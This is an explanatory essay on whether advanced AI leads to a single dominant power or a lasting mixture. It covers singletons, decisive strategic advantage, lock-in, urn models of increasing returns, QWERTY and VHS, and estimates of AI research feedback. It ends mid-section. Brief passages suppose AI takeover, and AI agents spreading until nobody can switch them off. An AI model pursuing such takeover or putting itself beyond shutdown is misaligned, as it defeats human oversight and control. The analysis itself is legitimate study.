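# Will advanced AI lead to one dominant outcome or a mixture?

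## What the question means and the four answers it allows

Researchers who study the long-run effects of AI have argued since the 2000s over whether the transition to advanced AI will leave the world with one dominant power or several. Some expect a single country, company or AI system to gain a lead that nobody else can close, and then to determine how everyone lives. Others expect several powers to come through the transition, with none able to dictate to the rest. A mixed outcome is a lasting state of this second kind, in which several actors, institutional forms or value systems each keep a substantial share.

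Most people in this debate assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and often superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond that level. They disagree about what happens to a lead in AI.

### How the dispute arose

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a note published in a journal in 2006, borrows a term from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member, for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition includes a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine that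 nobody could thwart. It excludes a government of the whole Earth if independent space colonies are within reach.

Bostrom also put forward a singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and thought it more likely true than not. One argument was that political units have grown over time, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to regional alliances and international bodies. The extrapolation is loose, because a trend toward larger units does not imply that their number will reach one, and alliances coordinate states without replacing them. Bostrom's other argument, which is more central to the later debate, was that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to stop everyone else from catching up.

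In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a live rematch in June 2011 and a book of the exchange in 2013. "Foom" was slang for an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (2008) expected future software, factories and colonies to depend heavily on everyone else, because the gains from a worldwide division of labour are so large. In a later post he warned that people can frame any big technology as a total war, and that such a war exists as soon as a substantial group believes in it.

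In the comments under that post, Yudkowsky described three ways a technology might progress. If progress is smooth enough, nobody takes all, even when the participants keep their discoveries secret. If it is steeper, secrecy lets one participant pull ahead by compound growth, while sharing keeps the leader's portion small. If there are cliffs, a single further discovery can give its finder the world, even after everyone has shared everything up to that point. Expectations are self-fulfilling only in the second case, where people who expect a race stop sharing and so cause one. Yudkowsky put AI in the third. Hanson replied that anyone who thinks AI is far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needs a very good argument, and that he had yet to see one. The next day Yudkowsky published a full reply, which used Bostrom's concept of a singleton to define "winner-take-all". A technology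 is winner-take-all if, other things being equal, some local entity tends to end up with the *option* of becoming a singleton, whether or not it takes that option.

The other central term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination, whether or not the holder tries. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines it more strictly as having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by the opponents. It is debatable how large a lead either definition requires. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a project with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times as productive and still account for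 only a modest fraction of world output. Another reader objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they came as a surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

The book gave less space to the alternative. *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. It names Hanson as perhaps the most vocal proponent of this scenario and cautions that the book's brief coverage probably does not reflect a wider consensus.

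Two Forethought papers have since revived the question. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, asks whether AGI would make it feasible to keep features of society unchanged for millions of years. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, predicts that an intelligence explosion would leave one country, or a coalition of allies, far more powerful than all others.

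RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines dominance through economics rather than conquest. A leader has such an advantage when economic feedback widens its gap over a follower until the follower cannot restore balance. The report simulates competition between the two under a wide range of assumptions and finds two robust patterns. In the first, early leads fade, partly through diffusion, the spread of a technology to those who lack it by sale, copying, theft or independent discovery. In the second, feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance. Self-improving AI can produce this feedback, but the model does not require it. Deployment can also generate data that improves the product, and profits can pay for infrastructure that rivals lack. The data feedback is an example of increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive or productive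 the more people already use it.

### One dominant what?

Researchers often call the number of dominant powers the polarity of the outcome. A world is unipolar if one actor holds decisive power and multipolar if several do. *The Polarity Problem* counts superintelligent systems and asks whether one or many will shape the future. Other researchers count countries, which can give a different answer.

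*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, describes a scenario in which the nuclear-armed states agree to put all frontier AI development into one complex of data centres, under inspection, where they build a single superintelligence that serves all their governments. The essay classifies this scenario as multipolar because no nation can overpower the others. Someone counting AI systems would call it unipolar. By Bostrom's definition it is arguably a singleton, since one agency would carry out the states' joint will.

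At least four kinds of thing can come to dominate: an actor, such as a state, a firm or an AI system; an institutional form, meaning a way of organising actors; a set of values; or a technology. Dominance in one of these respects does not imply dominance in another. For example, the United Nations has 193 member states and none of them rules the rest. Yet nearly all inhabited land belongs to a sovereign territorial state, and the chiefdoms and self-governing cities that once existed alongside such states have mostly gone. The world has therefore converged on one institutional form while remaining divided among many actors.

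The number of actors does not determine the diversity of values. Bostrom allows that a singleton could form without a conqueror if every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold fundamentally the same values, because the cultures together would then count as one agency in a broad sense. A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

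AI could become completely dominant as a technology without any actor becoming dominant. Takahashi describes an "ecosystem" scenario in which interdependent AI agents spread through society until nobody can switch them off, much as nobody can now switch off the internet or the power grid, but no agent gains a decisive strategic advantage. Diffusion would push toward this result, so evidence that AI spreads fast counts for the dominance of AI as a technology but usually against the dominance of whoever built it first.

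None of these counts determines whether the result is good. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* assigns a probability of about 17 percent to a unipolar ending among nations, 25 percent to a multipolar one and 58 percent to existential catastrophe. It classifies every AI takeover as an existential catastrophe, although the victorious AI systems could be one or many.

### Four possible answers

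Suppose we could rerun history many times from the same starting point, changing only chance events such as the weather, who is born and which experiment works first. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* uses a similar thought experiment, with an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, to give meaning to the probability that an institution lasts. With two rivals, A and B, the reruns could show four broad patterns. The invented numbers below show A's final share of power in five reruns.

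| Answer | A's share in five reruns (percent) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner every time | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 |
| One winner, but a different one each time | 100, 100, 0, 100, 0 | 60 |
| A mixture with predictable shares | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 |
| A mixture whose shares depend on accidents | 85, 40, 70, 30, 75 | 60 |

The four answers differ in how concentrated power is at the end of a run and how much the result varies between runs. An average share measures neither. For example, a forecast that A can expect 60 percent of future power fits three of the four rows, which describe very different worlds. The sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, separates them better. It equals 1 in any run with a single winner, and 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 in a run that ends sixty to forty. Urn models, in which each draw changes the odds of the next, can produce several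 of these patterns from very similar rules.

A claim that AI "tends toward one outcome" can mean either of the rows with a single winner. It may mean that somebody ends up dominant, whoever that is, or that a particular country or value system does. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is only the first kind of claim. The difference matters for anyone who wants to influence events, because a month's head start for a rival may decide who wins if the winner varies between reruns, but has no lasting effect if the same winner emerges every time.

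Takahashi explains how a single winner could emerge by luck. Suppose one agent happens to gain a temporary advantage in resources. Normally the others catch up, but if the agent makes its advantage decisive before they do, the accident becomes permanent. Takahashi calls this a "frozen accident". Every run of the process produces a single winner, but nobody can predict which agent it will be.

Predictions about values have the same ambiguity. *AGI and Lock-in* lists two views, that Darwinian pressure will drive life toward maximal reproductive fitness and that moral reflection will lead it to some specific higher goal. On either view, the final values are the same in every rerun. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue instead that civilisation could settle into many different stable forms, depending on what happens early on. But they claim only that this is feasible, and they concede that most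 people might reach fairly similar ideas of the good after thinking for long enough.

Real history runs only once. If it ends with one winner, that result fits "the same winner every time" and "a different winner each time" equally well. To choose between them, we need to know how close the runner-up came and whether the winner's lead began with a durable advantage or with luck.

### Concentration and permanence

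How concentrated power becomes is a separate question from how long the arrangement lasts, though people often conflate the two. The blog essay *Paths to singleton* treats a singleton, once achieved, as overwhelmingly likely to be stable. Bostrom's definition does give a singleton the means to stay in place, but it doesn't specify what the singleton will want to do with them.

Path dependence means that the outcome depends on the order of past events and not only on present conditions. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. *AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of the future as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before then, and a much smaller set of possibilities has non-trivial probability afterwards. If we reran history many times from 2020 and many times from 2060, and the endings varied far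 less in the second batch, lock-in happened between those years.

Defining lock-in as a fall in uncertainty has some odd consequences. Human extinction counts as lock-in, and so does an event that guarantees lasting plurality, such as many independent groups setting off to colonise space in different directions, after which no one could ever coordinate them. If A was certain to win all along, A's victory locks nothing in, because there was no uncertainty to remove.

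The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in by whether key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. His definition sounds more natural but handles one central case badly. A ruler who could change course at any time, but predictably never will, has locked in the future under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's uncertainty definition, but arguably not under Ord's. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's opinions from a thoughtful society that has become unlikely to change its mind. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds that lock-in is a large and predictable amount of path dependence, with no sharp boundary between it and the ordinary kind.

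An outcome can be dominated by one power or mixed, and it can be permanent or temporary, which gives four cases. Three of the examples come from *Persistent Path-Dependence*. The fourth is the present day, which *Paths to singleton* describes as a potentially unstable multipolar arrangement.

| | Open: many long-run outcomes remain likely | Locked in: few remain likely |
|---|---|---|
| **One power** | A world dictator who may yet cede power or rethink their values | A global hegemon whose AGI enforces a fixed constitution indefinitely |
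| **Many powers** | Today's competing states | Star systems under many different owners, each too costly for the others to conquer |

The future could still go several ways under a dictator, but the odds would be different. MacAskill thinks extensive reflection would be less likely, because a dictator faces no pressure to answer opposing arguments and never has to hear them.

The division of star systems depends on defence dominance, meaning technology that makes holding territory or resources much easier than taking them. If defence dominance lasted, whoever held a system at the start could hold it for good, and the first allocation would shape everything after it, even without a singleton. Of the four cases, this one needs the strongest assumption about the future, because defence would have to stay ahead until there was nothing important left to invent. Castles and trenches also favoured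 defenders until someone found a way past them, as MacAskill notes.

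## When self-reinforcing adoption ends in monopoly and when in a mixture

All four answers can come from increasing returns, which arise when a technology gets cheaper and better as more people use it, or when people benefit from using the same system as everyone else. Increasing returns sometimes lead to a single winner, but they can also produce a lasting mixture. The outcome depends mainly on how fast the influence of past choices grows.

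### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the standard model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, choose at once and keep what they chose. Half of them, the R-types, have a natural preference for A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Both types also get more from a technology the more people adopted it before them. The economic historian Douglas Puffert illustrates the model with these payoffs, adapted from Arthur:

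| Earlier adoptions of the chosen technology | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-type choosing A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| R-type choosing B | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| S-type choosing A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| S-type choosing B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

The observer knows everything except the order in which the two types arrive. Arthur calls whatever determines that order "historical small events". These events need not be truly random, as long as the observer doesn't know them.

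At first everyone follows their own taste. An S-type's preference for B is worth 2 points and each earlier adoption is worth 0.1, so a lead of 20 adoptions for A cancels the preference. If 80 people have adopted A and 60 have adopted B, an S-type gets 16 points from either one. After one more adoption of A, S-types choose A too. R-types already choose A, so nobody adopts B again. B can win in the same way if it gains a large enough lead.

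Until then, A's lead follows a random walk. It rises by one when an R-type arrives and falls by one when an S-type does, and the two are equally likely. A lead of 20 for either A or B is an absorbing barrier, meaning the walk cannot come back after crossing it. The walk will eventually cross one of these barriers, so A and B cannot share the market forever. From a tie, each has an even chance of winning. If A is ten ahead, its chance is about 75 percent.

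On average, 400 people choose before either technology gets 20 adopters ahead. The outcome is then practically decided, even though A might have only 210 adopters to B's 190.

Every run still ends in monopoly, but an uneven mix of adopters can make the winner predictable. If 55 percent of arrivals are R-types, A wins from a level start about 98 percent of the time, according to the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement of the model.

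Diminishing returns reverse the feedback. Hydroelectric power, for instance, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Once A is far enough ahead, even R-types switch to B, so the barriers push the walk back instead of absorbing it. A lead that can never exceed 20 becomes trivial as the market grows, and the shares approach 50:50. The shares also approach 50:50 under constant returns, where everyone follows their own taste. A's lead then has no limit, but after 10,000 adoptions it is typically around 100, or 1 percent of the market.

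Increasing returns do not guarantee a monopoly, because, as Arthur pointed out, both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption level off. Suppose the payoffs in the table stop rising at 50 adoptions. An S-type can never get more than 13 from A, and gets at least that much from B once B has 30 adopters. After both technologies pass 30, no lead is large enough to make anyone choose against their own taste, and the market tends toward an even split. A could still take the whole market by getting more than 20 adopters ahead before B reaches 30, but that rarely happens in so few adoptions.

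Even returns that rise without limit may not produce a monopoly if they rise slowly. If the payoff goes up by a fixed amount each time adoption doubles, a technology's advantage depends on the ratio of its adopters to its rival's, not the gap between them, and that ratio drifts toward one while people follow their own tastes. Bassanini and Dosi (1999), in *Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Rate of Convergence*, conclude that unbounded increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for monopoly. The outcome depends on how strong the returns are relative to how much adopters differ.

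### Pólya urns and the monopoly theorem

Arthur's model, with its two types and straight-line payoffs, is a special case. Mathematicians use urn models, which go back to George Pólya, to find the general boundary between monopoly and mixture.

An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills up, but at a different value in each run. Every final share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely, as Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*.

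In the generalised version, the balls are adopters and the colours are competing options. Let X_i be the number of adopters that option i has so far, and let F(k) be the pull of an option with k adopters. The next adopter picks option i with probability

F(X_i) / [F(X_1) + F(X_2) + … + F(X_m)],

where m is the number of options. A common choice is F(k) = k^β. Doubling an option's adopters then multiplies its pull by about 1.4 if β = 0.5, by 2 if β = 1 (Pólya's original urn) and by 4 if β = 2.

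Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, bring together what mathematicians know about the long run. The central theorem, for options that share the same F, is that one option takes all but finitely many adoptions exactly when the infinite sum

1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + …

is finite. If the sum is infinite, every option goes on gaining adopters for ever.

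The proof gives each option its own clock, which rings after a random wait and adds one adopter at each ring. The wait averages 1/F(k) when the option has k adopters, so the clocks of popular options ring faster. If the waits are exponentially distributed, the order of the rings has the same probabilities as the urn. The sum of 1/F(k) is then the average time that an option starting with one adopter needs to gain infinitely many. If the sum is finite, each option would get there in a finite time, and the first to do so leaves its rivals stuck at finite numbers. If the sum is infinite, no option gets there in a finite time, so every option keeps gaining adopters.

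For F(k) = k^β, the sum is finite exactly when β is above 1. For example, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64, while 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. So if the options are equally good, there are three possibilities:

- If β is below 1, the options end with equal shares, whatever the starting position.
- If β is exactly 1, every option keeps a share, and chance determines how large it is.
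- If β is above 1, one option ends up with practically everything, and chance helps to determine which.

The outcome at β = 1 is sensitive to small changes in F. If F(k) = k log k, which grows only slightly faster than k, one option's share approaches 100 percent, although its rivals keep gaining occasional adopters.

These results describe the infinitely long run, which may be too far off to matter. For β between 0.5 and 1, the gap in shares shrinks in proportion to n^(β−1), where n is the number of adoptions. With β = 0.9, the market must grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap. An earlier paper by Bassanini and Dosi (1998), *Competing Technologies, International Diffusion and the Rate of Convergence*, argues that markets usually approach sharing so slowly that conditions change before the shares settle, but can approach monopoly faster. That would explain why stable monopolies are more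 common than stable sharing in fast-changing markets with increasing returns, even if the underlying feedback allows both.

Spillovers between options have a similar effect, which is strong in theory but sometimes negligible in practice. Suppose each draw from an urn adds ten balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour. The shares always approach 50:50, and they still would if each draw added a thousand balls of the colour drawn and one of the other. Pemantle notes that many people find this counterintuitive. But the shares can take very long to even out. At ten to one, the urn has to grow about 45-fold to halve an imbalance, and at a thousand to one it has to grow by a factor with 151 digits.

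### When one option is better

Competing options are rarely equally good, so let the pull of option i be α_i k^β, where α_i measures its intrinsic quality. Suppose A is 10 percent better than B, with α_A = 1.1 and α_B = 1.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that if β is below 1, the final shares are proportional to α_i^(1/(1−β)). A ends with about 52 percent of the market if β = 0, 55 percent if β = 0.5, and 72 percent if β = 0.9. Feedback amplifies the difference in quality, but B keeps a predictable share.

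If β is exactly 1, A's share approaches 100 percent in every run, however small its advantage, but this can take a very long time. If both options start with 50 adopters, A needs about five trillion adopters before it has ten times as many as B.

If β is above 1, either option can win. Once both have many adopters, the one with the larger α_i X_i^(β−1) will probably win. At β = 2, A's better quality makes up for B having up to 10 percent more adopters. At β = 1.1, it makes up for B having up to 2.6 times as many. Stronger feedback therefore makes an early lead matter more and quality matter less. If the pull grows exponentially with the number of adopters, a fixed quality advantage makes no difference in a large market.

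The regimes match the four answers as follows:

| Feedback | Options equally good | One option slightly better |
|---|---|---|
| β below 1 | A mixture with predictable, equal shares | A mixture with predictable, unequal shares |
| β = 1 | A mixture whose shares depend on accidents | The same winner every time |
| β above 1 | One winner, but a different one each time | One winner, usually the better option unless it starts too far behind |

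The bottom row assumes that the options start close together. If one has a large enough lead, it will win in nearly every rerun.

Suppose A has 60 adopters, B has 40 and they are equally good. If the chance of picking each is proportional to its number of adopters raised to the power β, the next adopter picks A with probability 55 percent when β = 0.5, 60 percent when β = 1 and 69 percent when β = 2 (60² = 3,600 out of 3,600 + 1,600). The first case leads back to an even split and the last to monopoly, but someone watching only a handful of adoptions could hardly tell the three cases apart.

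For β = 2, if the two options start with N + d and N − d adopters, the leader's chance of ending up with the monopoly is about Φ(d√(6/N)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If they start with 60 and 40 adopters, N is 50 and d is 10, so the chance is about Φ(3.46), or more than 99.9 percent. If they start with 6 and 4, N is 5 and d is 1, so the chance is about Φ(1.10), or 86 percent. The second figure is rough because the approximation is meant for large numbers of adopters.

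A 6:4 split among 10 adopters gives the leader the same share as 60:40 among 100, but each new adopter changes the shares more, so there is more room for luck. Among 10,000 adopters, a 51:49 split is as decisive as 60:40 is among 100. Lock-in, defined as a fall in uncertainty, can therefore happen while the follower still holds almost half the market.

### Can foresight override the accident?

Arthur assumes that adopters are shortsighted and that nobody owns or promotes the technologies. These assumptions matter most in a second example, where all adopters have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and its value rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at only 4 but rises by 3 for every ten. The first adopter picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later adopter picks A too. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, whereas B would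 have been worth 34 if everyone had chosen it.

In *Path Dependence* (1998), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that people would let this happen, because they argue that an inefficient outcome is a profit opportunity. If somebody owns B, they can sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the money later. In this example, subsidies worth 63 points would carry B through its first 20 adoptions, after which adopters would get at least as much from B as from an unused A. Over 100 adopters, B is worth 390 points more than A. A's owner could offer subsidies too, but has less to gain. If nobody owns B, its potential users could agree to adopt it together, or a large firm could switch on its own.

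Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that ordinary foresight is often enough to prevent lock-in. Newlyweds buy a dinner service for eight before they know three other couples in town, and people bought CD players when most music was still on vinyl. This argument depends on reading the payoffs to mean that an early adopter benefits when others join later, as the owner of a telephone does. In Arthur's model, the first person to choose B gets 4 whatever happens afterwards, so foresight does not help unless somebody compensates that person. Arthur noted that rational expectations about what others will choose can even strengthen lock-in, because people who expect A to prevail have a reason to choose it.

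If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, accidents have less influence on who wins, but a mixture is no more likely. In their account, the sponsor of the better technology still captures the whole market, so the winner is more predictable.

### The QWERTY dispute

Economists have argued about this mostly through the example of the typewriter keyboard. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in the QWERTY layout to stop his machine from jamming, a problem later designs did not have. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY became the standard because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave more typists a reason to learn QWERTY. When August Dvorak introduced a supposedly much faster layout in the 1930s, hardly anyone switched. David repeated a claim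 that typists who retrained would recover the cost within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis found that most of the evidence for the Dvorak layout came from Dvorak himself. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak supervised a frequently cited US Navy study, which they judged transparently rigged. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the layout's advantage at no more than 2 to 6 percent, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10 percent. Puffert accepts that the cost of switching would exceed the benefit.

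That refutes the popular story that the world is stuck with a terrible keyboard, but it does not settle whether QWERTY won by accident in the 1880s. Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of the typing schools. They suggested that manufacturers could have taught typing on their own layouts, but did not show that any did so when QWERTY was becoming dominant. They also inferred from the fierce competition between manufacturers that QWERTY must have been among the best layouts available. That inference is plausible but indirect. Puffert finds David's evidence for feedback from trained typists inconclusive too.

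The two sides also disagree about what counts as an objection to standard economics. Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into harmless cases, cases that people regret but could not have foreseen, and cases where people failed to make a better choice that was available. They accept that the first two are common, but deny that anyone has documented the third in a private market. David replied that the third category is incoherent. Puffert replied that the interesting cases usually involve poor foresight, so they belong in the second category, and that path dependence also affects who gains and who loses. This last point is the important one for the question of who will dominate the world, because the citizens of two rival powers care which of them wins, even if an economist would call both outcomes efficient.

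Home video recorders are a better case for the critics. Sony's Betamax format had a two-year head start and still lost to VHS, which could record longer. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that markets can leave a path when something better comes along. Puffert cites research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that suppliers and distributors also backed VHS because they saw others backing it. Quality and feedback both seem to have contributed to VHS's win, as they do to outcomes in the urn when β is above 1.

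Broadcasters, meanwhile, standardised on Beta, which was easier to edit. They rarely exchanged tapes with home users, so they lost little by using a different format. A mixture can thus consist of local monopolies. Bassanini and Dosi similarly conclude that countries can settle on one standard or several, depending on whether matching foreigners brings more benefit than matching compatriots. QWERTY and AZERTY keyboards coexist in this way, as do different railway gauges.

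### When the options are societies

The urn model leaves out much of what societies do to one another, so it only partly describes how countries or value systems compete for people, capital or territory. Some of the mathematics still applies. For example, if a few governments or firms make the important decisions, there are few draws from the urn, and a 60 percent share is less secure than it would be with millions of small adopters.

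The first omission is strategy. Arthur assumed that technologies are open to everyone and that nobody manipulates the competition. In Gottfried and Grosskinsky's urn, an option's pull depends only on its own number of adopters. But a state can respond to a rival's growth by imposing sanctions, copying its methods or forming an alliance against it. If these responses get stronger as the leader grows, the leader's pull may stop rising with its size, and a high β measured early would give a misleading forecast.

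The urn model also leaves out force. In the model, no option ever loses an adopter, so a follower's share shrinks only because the leader grows faster, whereas a conqueror can take what the follower already has. Force also undermines the argument that people will bargain their way out of a bad outcome, as Liebowitz and Margolis concede. For much of history most people did not choose their government, and slaves did not choose slavery. A despot's subjects cannot write an enforceable contract that pays the despot to leave, so bad arrangements may last a long time. Sponsorship and foresight therefore offer less protection against accidents in politics than in the market for video recorders.

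Mergers can overturn a lead that looks decisive. Suppose three equally attractive powers hold 40, 30 and 30 units of resources, and β = 2. The largest has a 47 percent chance of gaining the next unit. If the two smaller ones unite, they hold 60 units against 40, and the former leader's chance falls to 31 percent. By the approximation above, its chance of eventually taking everything is less than one in a thousand. A coalition has this effect only if it acts as one. If the two allies still compete with each other for each new unit, the leader's chance of gaining the next one stays at 47 percent.

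Finally, the standard urn has a fixed list of options, so the monopoly theorem concerns a contest among options present from the start, although Pemantle's survey mentions urns that new types can enter. At β = 2, a newcomer with one adopter, facing an incumbent with 100, would have about one chance in 10,000 of winning the next adopter, and would need roughly 100 times the incumbent's quality to compete on equal terms. Newcomers do much better when they bring a new technology for which the incumbent's users are no advantage.

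## Whether a lead in AI research grows or shrinks

AI has a source of increasing returns that keyboards and video recorders lacked, because a good enough AI system can help build a better one. A company with a small lead might therefore use its AI to widen that lead. But its rivals' AI systems help them do research too, and every company learns a great deal from the others. The feedback could speed up the whole field without widening the lead.

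### How the feedback works

Suppose AI systems take over all the thinking that goes into AI research. When they find a better training method, the next system is a better researcher, or the company can run more copies of it on the same chips. This stronger workforce then finds the next improvement. But improvements get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. Progress speeds up only if the workforce's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

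Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, express this condition with a number, r, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. A doubling of quality means any improvement as useful as halving the cost of running the AI.

If r is exactly 1, quality doubles at a steady rate. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The threshold is the same as in the urn models, where one option takes everything if β is above 1. If r starts above 1, the acceleration eventually stops because r falls as the technology approaches physical limits.

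Estimates of r come from the history of software. Davidson and colleagues cite figures of about 1.4 for training image classifiers, 0.8 for chess programs and 1.1 for linear programming. These figures cover only ways of doing existing tasks with less computing power, so they leave out new abilities. After allowing for the resources that experiments require, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that r is between 0.5 and 2. Davidson and colleagues think there is about an even chance that the software feedback alone would produce acceleration.

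AI could also design better chips and, with robots, build more of them. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 65 percent for chip design alone, 80 percent for chip production alone, and 90 percent for all three kinds of feedback together. These estimates exclude regulation and other human delays. One AI company would also find it harder to keep the benefits of chip feedback to itself, because the chips come from firms such as Nvidia and TSMC, which also supply its rivals.

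### Do experiments hold it back?

Critics of the intelligence explosion argue that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and that experiments need chips. If a project takes six months of thinking and six months of experiments, infinitely fast thinkers would still need six months to finish it. Once thinking takes no time, better AI researchers would not help without more computing power.

A weaker version of the objection accepts that more thinking can partly make up for scarce chips. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, used a formula with this kind of partial substitution in July to estimate how much AI coding agents had helped researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Under this formula, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

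The same kind of formula lowers r. For chip design, Davidson and colleagues started with an r of about 5 for all research inputs together. They assumed that human thinking made up 60 percent of those inputs, which cut r to 3. The same proportional cut would lower r for image classifiers from 1.4 to 0.84, and the acceleration would disappear.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can do more of both as research advances. That could keep the feedback going, though their range for r includes values well below 1. In a survey described in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median respondent would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power to keep AI coding agents for three months. A team that spent most of its time waiting for chips probably wouldn't give up that much, so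 OpenAI's researchers do not seem to regard chips as the only constraint.

The size of the experiment bottleneck affects the gaps between companies as well as the speed of research. If thinking matters most, a company with slightly better AI might pull far ahead of rivals that have just as many chips. If experiments matter most, the company with the most chips has the advantage, and its lead can change only as fast as companies buy chips and build data centres.

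### What acceleration does to a fixed delay

Suppose two companies follow the same path, with the follower always three months behind, and the leader's next doubling takes a year. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's, and how long the leader takes to reach that point.

| r | At the start | After four doublings | After ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
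| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.02 (15 years) | 1.0002 (about 1,000 years) |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 (4 years) | 1.19 (10 years) |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.67 (2.6 years) | 11 (3.3 years) |

The range that Eth and Davidson consider reasonable therefore includes futures in which a three-month delay matters little and futures in which it matters enormously. Even in the bottom row, though, the follower reaches each level three months after the leader. In the urn, time is counted in adoptions, so the first option to reach infinity leaves the others stuck for good. In AI research, the follower catches up when progress levels off near the physical limits. The leader then loses its advantage unless it has already done something decisive, such as disabling its rival's data centres.

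Unequal resources make a longer-lasting difference. If research speed is proportional to computing power and the follower has half as much, every doubling takes the follower twice as long as the leader. If r is 2, the delay would grow from three months to almost three years by the fourth doubling. RAND's model addresses the economic question of whether a leader can turn better AI into more chips.

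### Kokotajlo's argument and retraction

In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress had no sudden jumps. He took his premise from Paul Christiano, who expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that at several points in the industrial era, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. Technology companies often have leads of that length, so Kokotajlo put the chance of a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more, given this kind of progress.

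One commenter doubted the historical comparison, arguing that the German army of 1939, sent back to 1910, would soon have run out of fuel and other supplies because the industry of 1910 could not have replaced them. A company with excellent software might face a similar problem if the factories and power stations it relied on were no better than anyone else's.

Kokotajlo later retracted the argument for a different reason. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. As everyone speeds up, staying a year ahead takes more and more secret ideas. He compared rivals that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

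His model assumes that a project discovers new ideas in proportion to the number it can use. In both cases below, the leader starts with 200 ideas, the follower starts with 100, and the leader's stock doubles every year. In the first case, everyone hoards, and each project doubles its own stock every year. In the second, each project discovers only 10 percent of its stock per year, and public research gives each project nine times as many new ideas as the leader finds in-house. The lead in months is the number of months since the leader had as many ideas as the follower has now.

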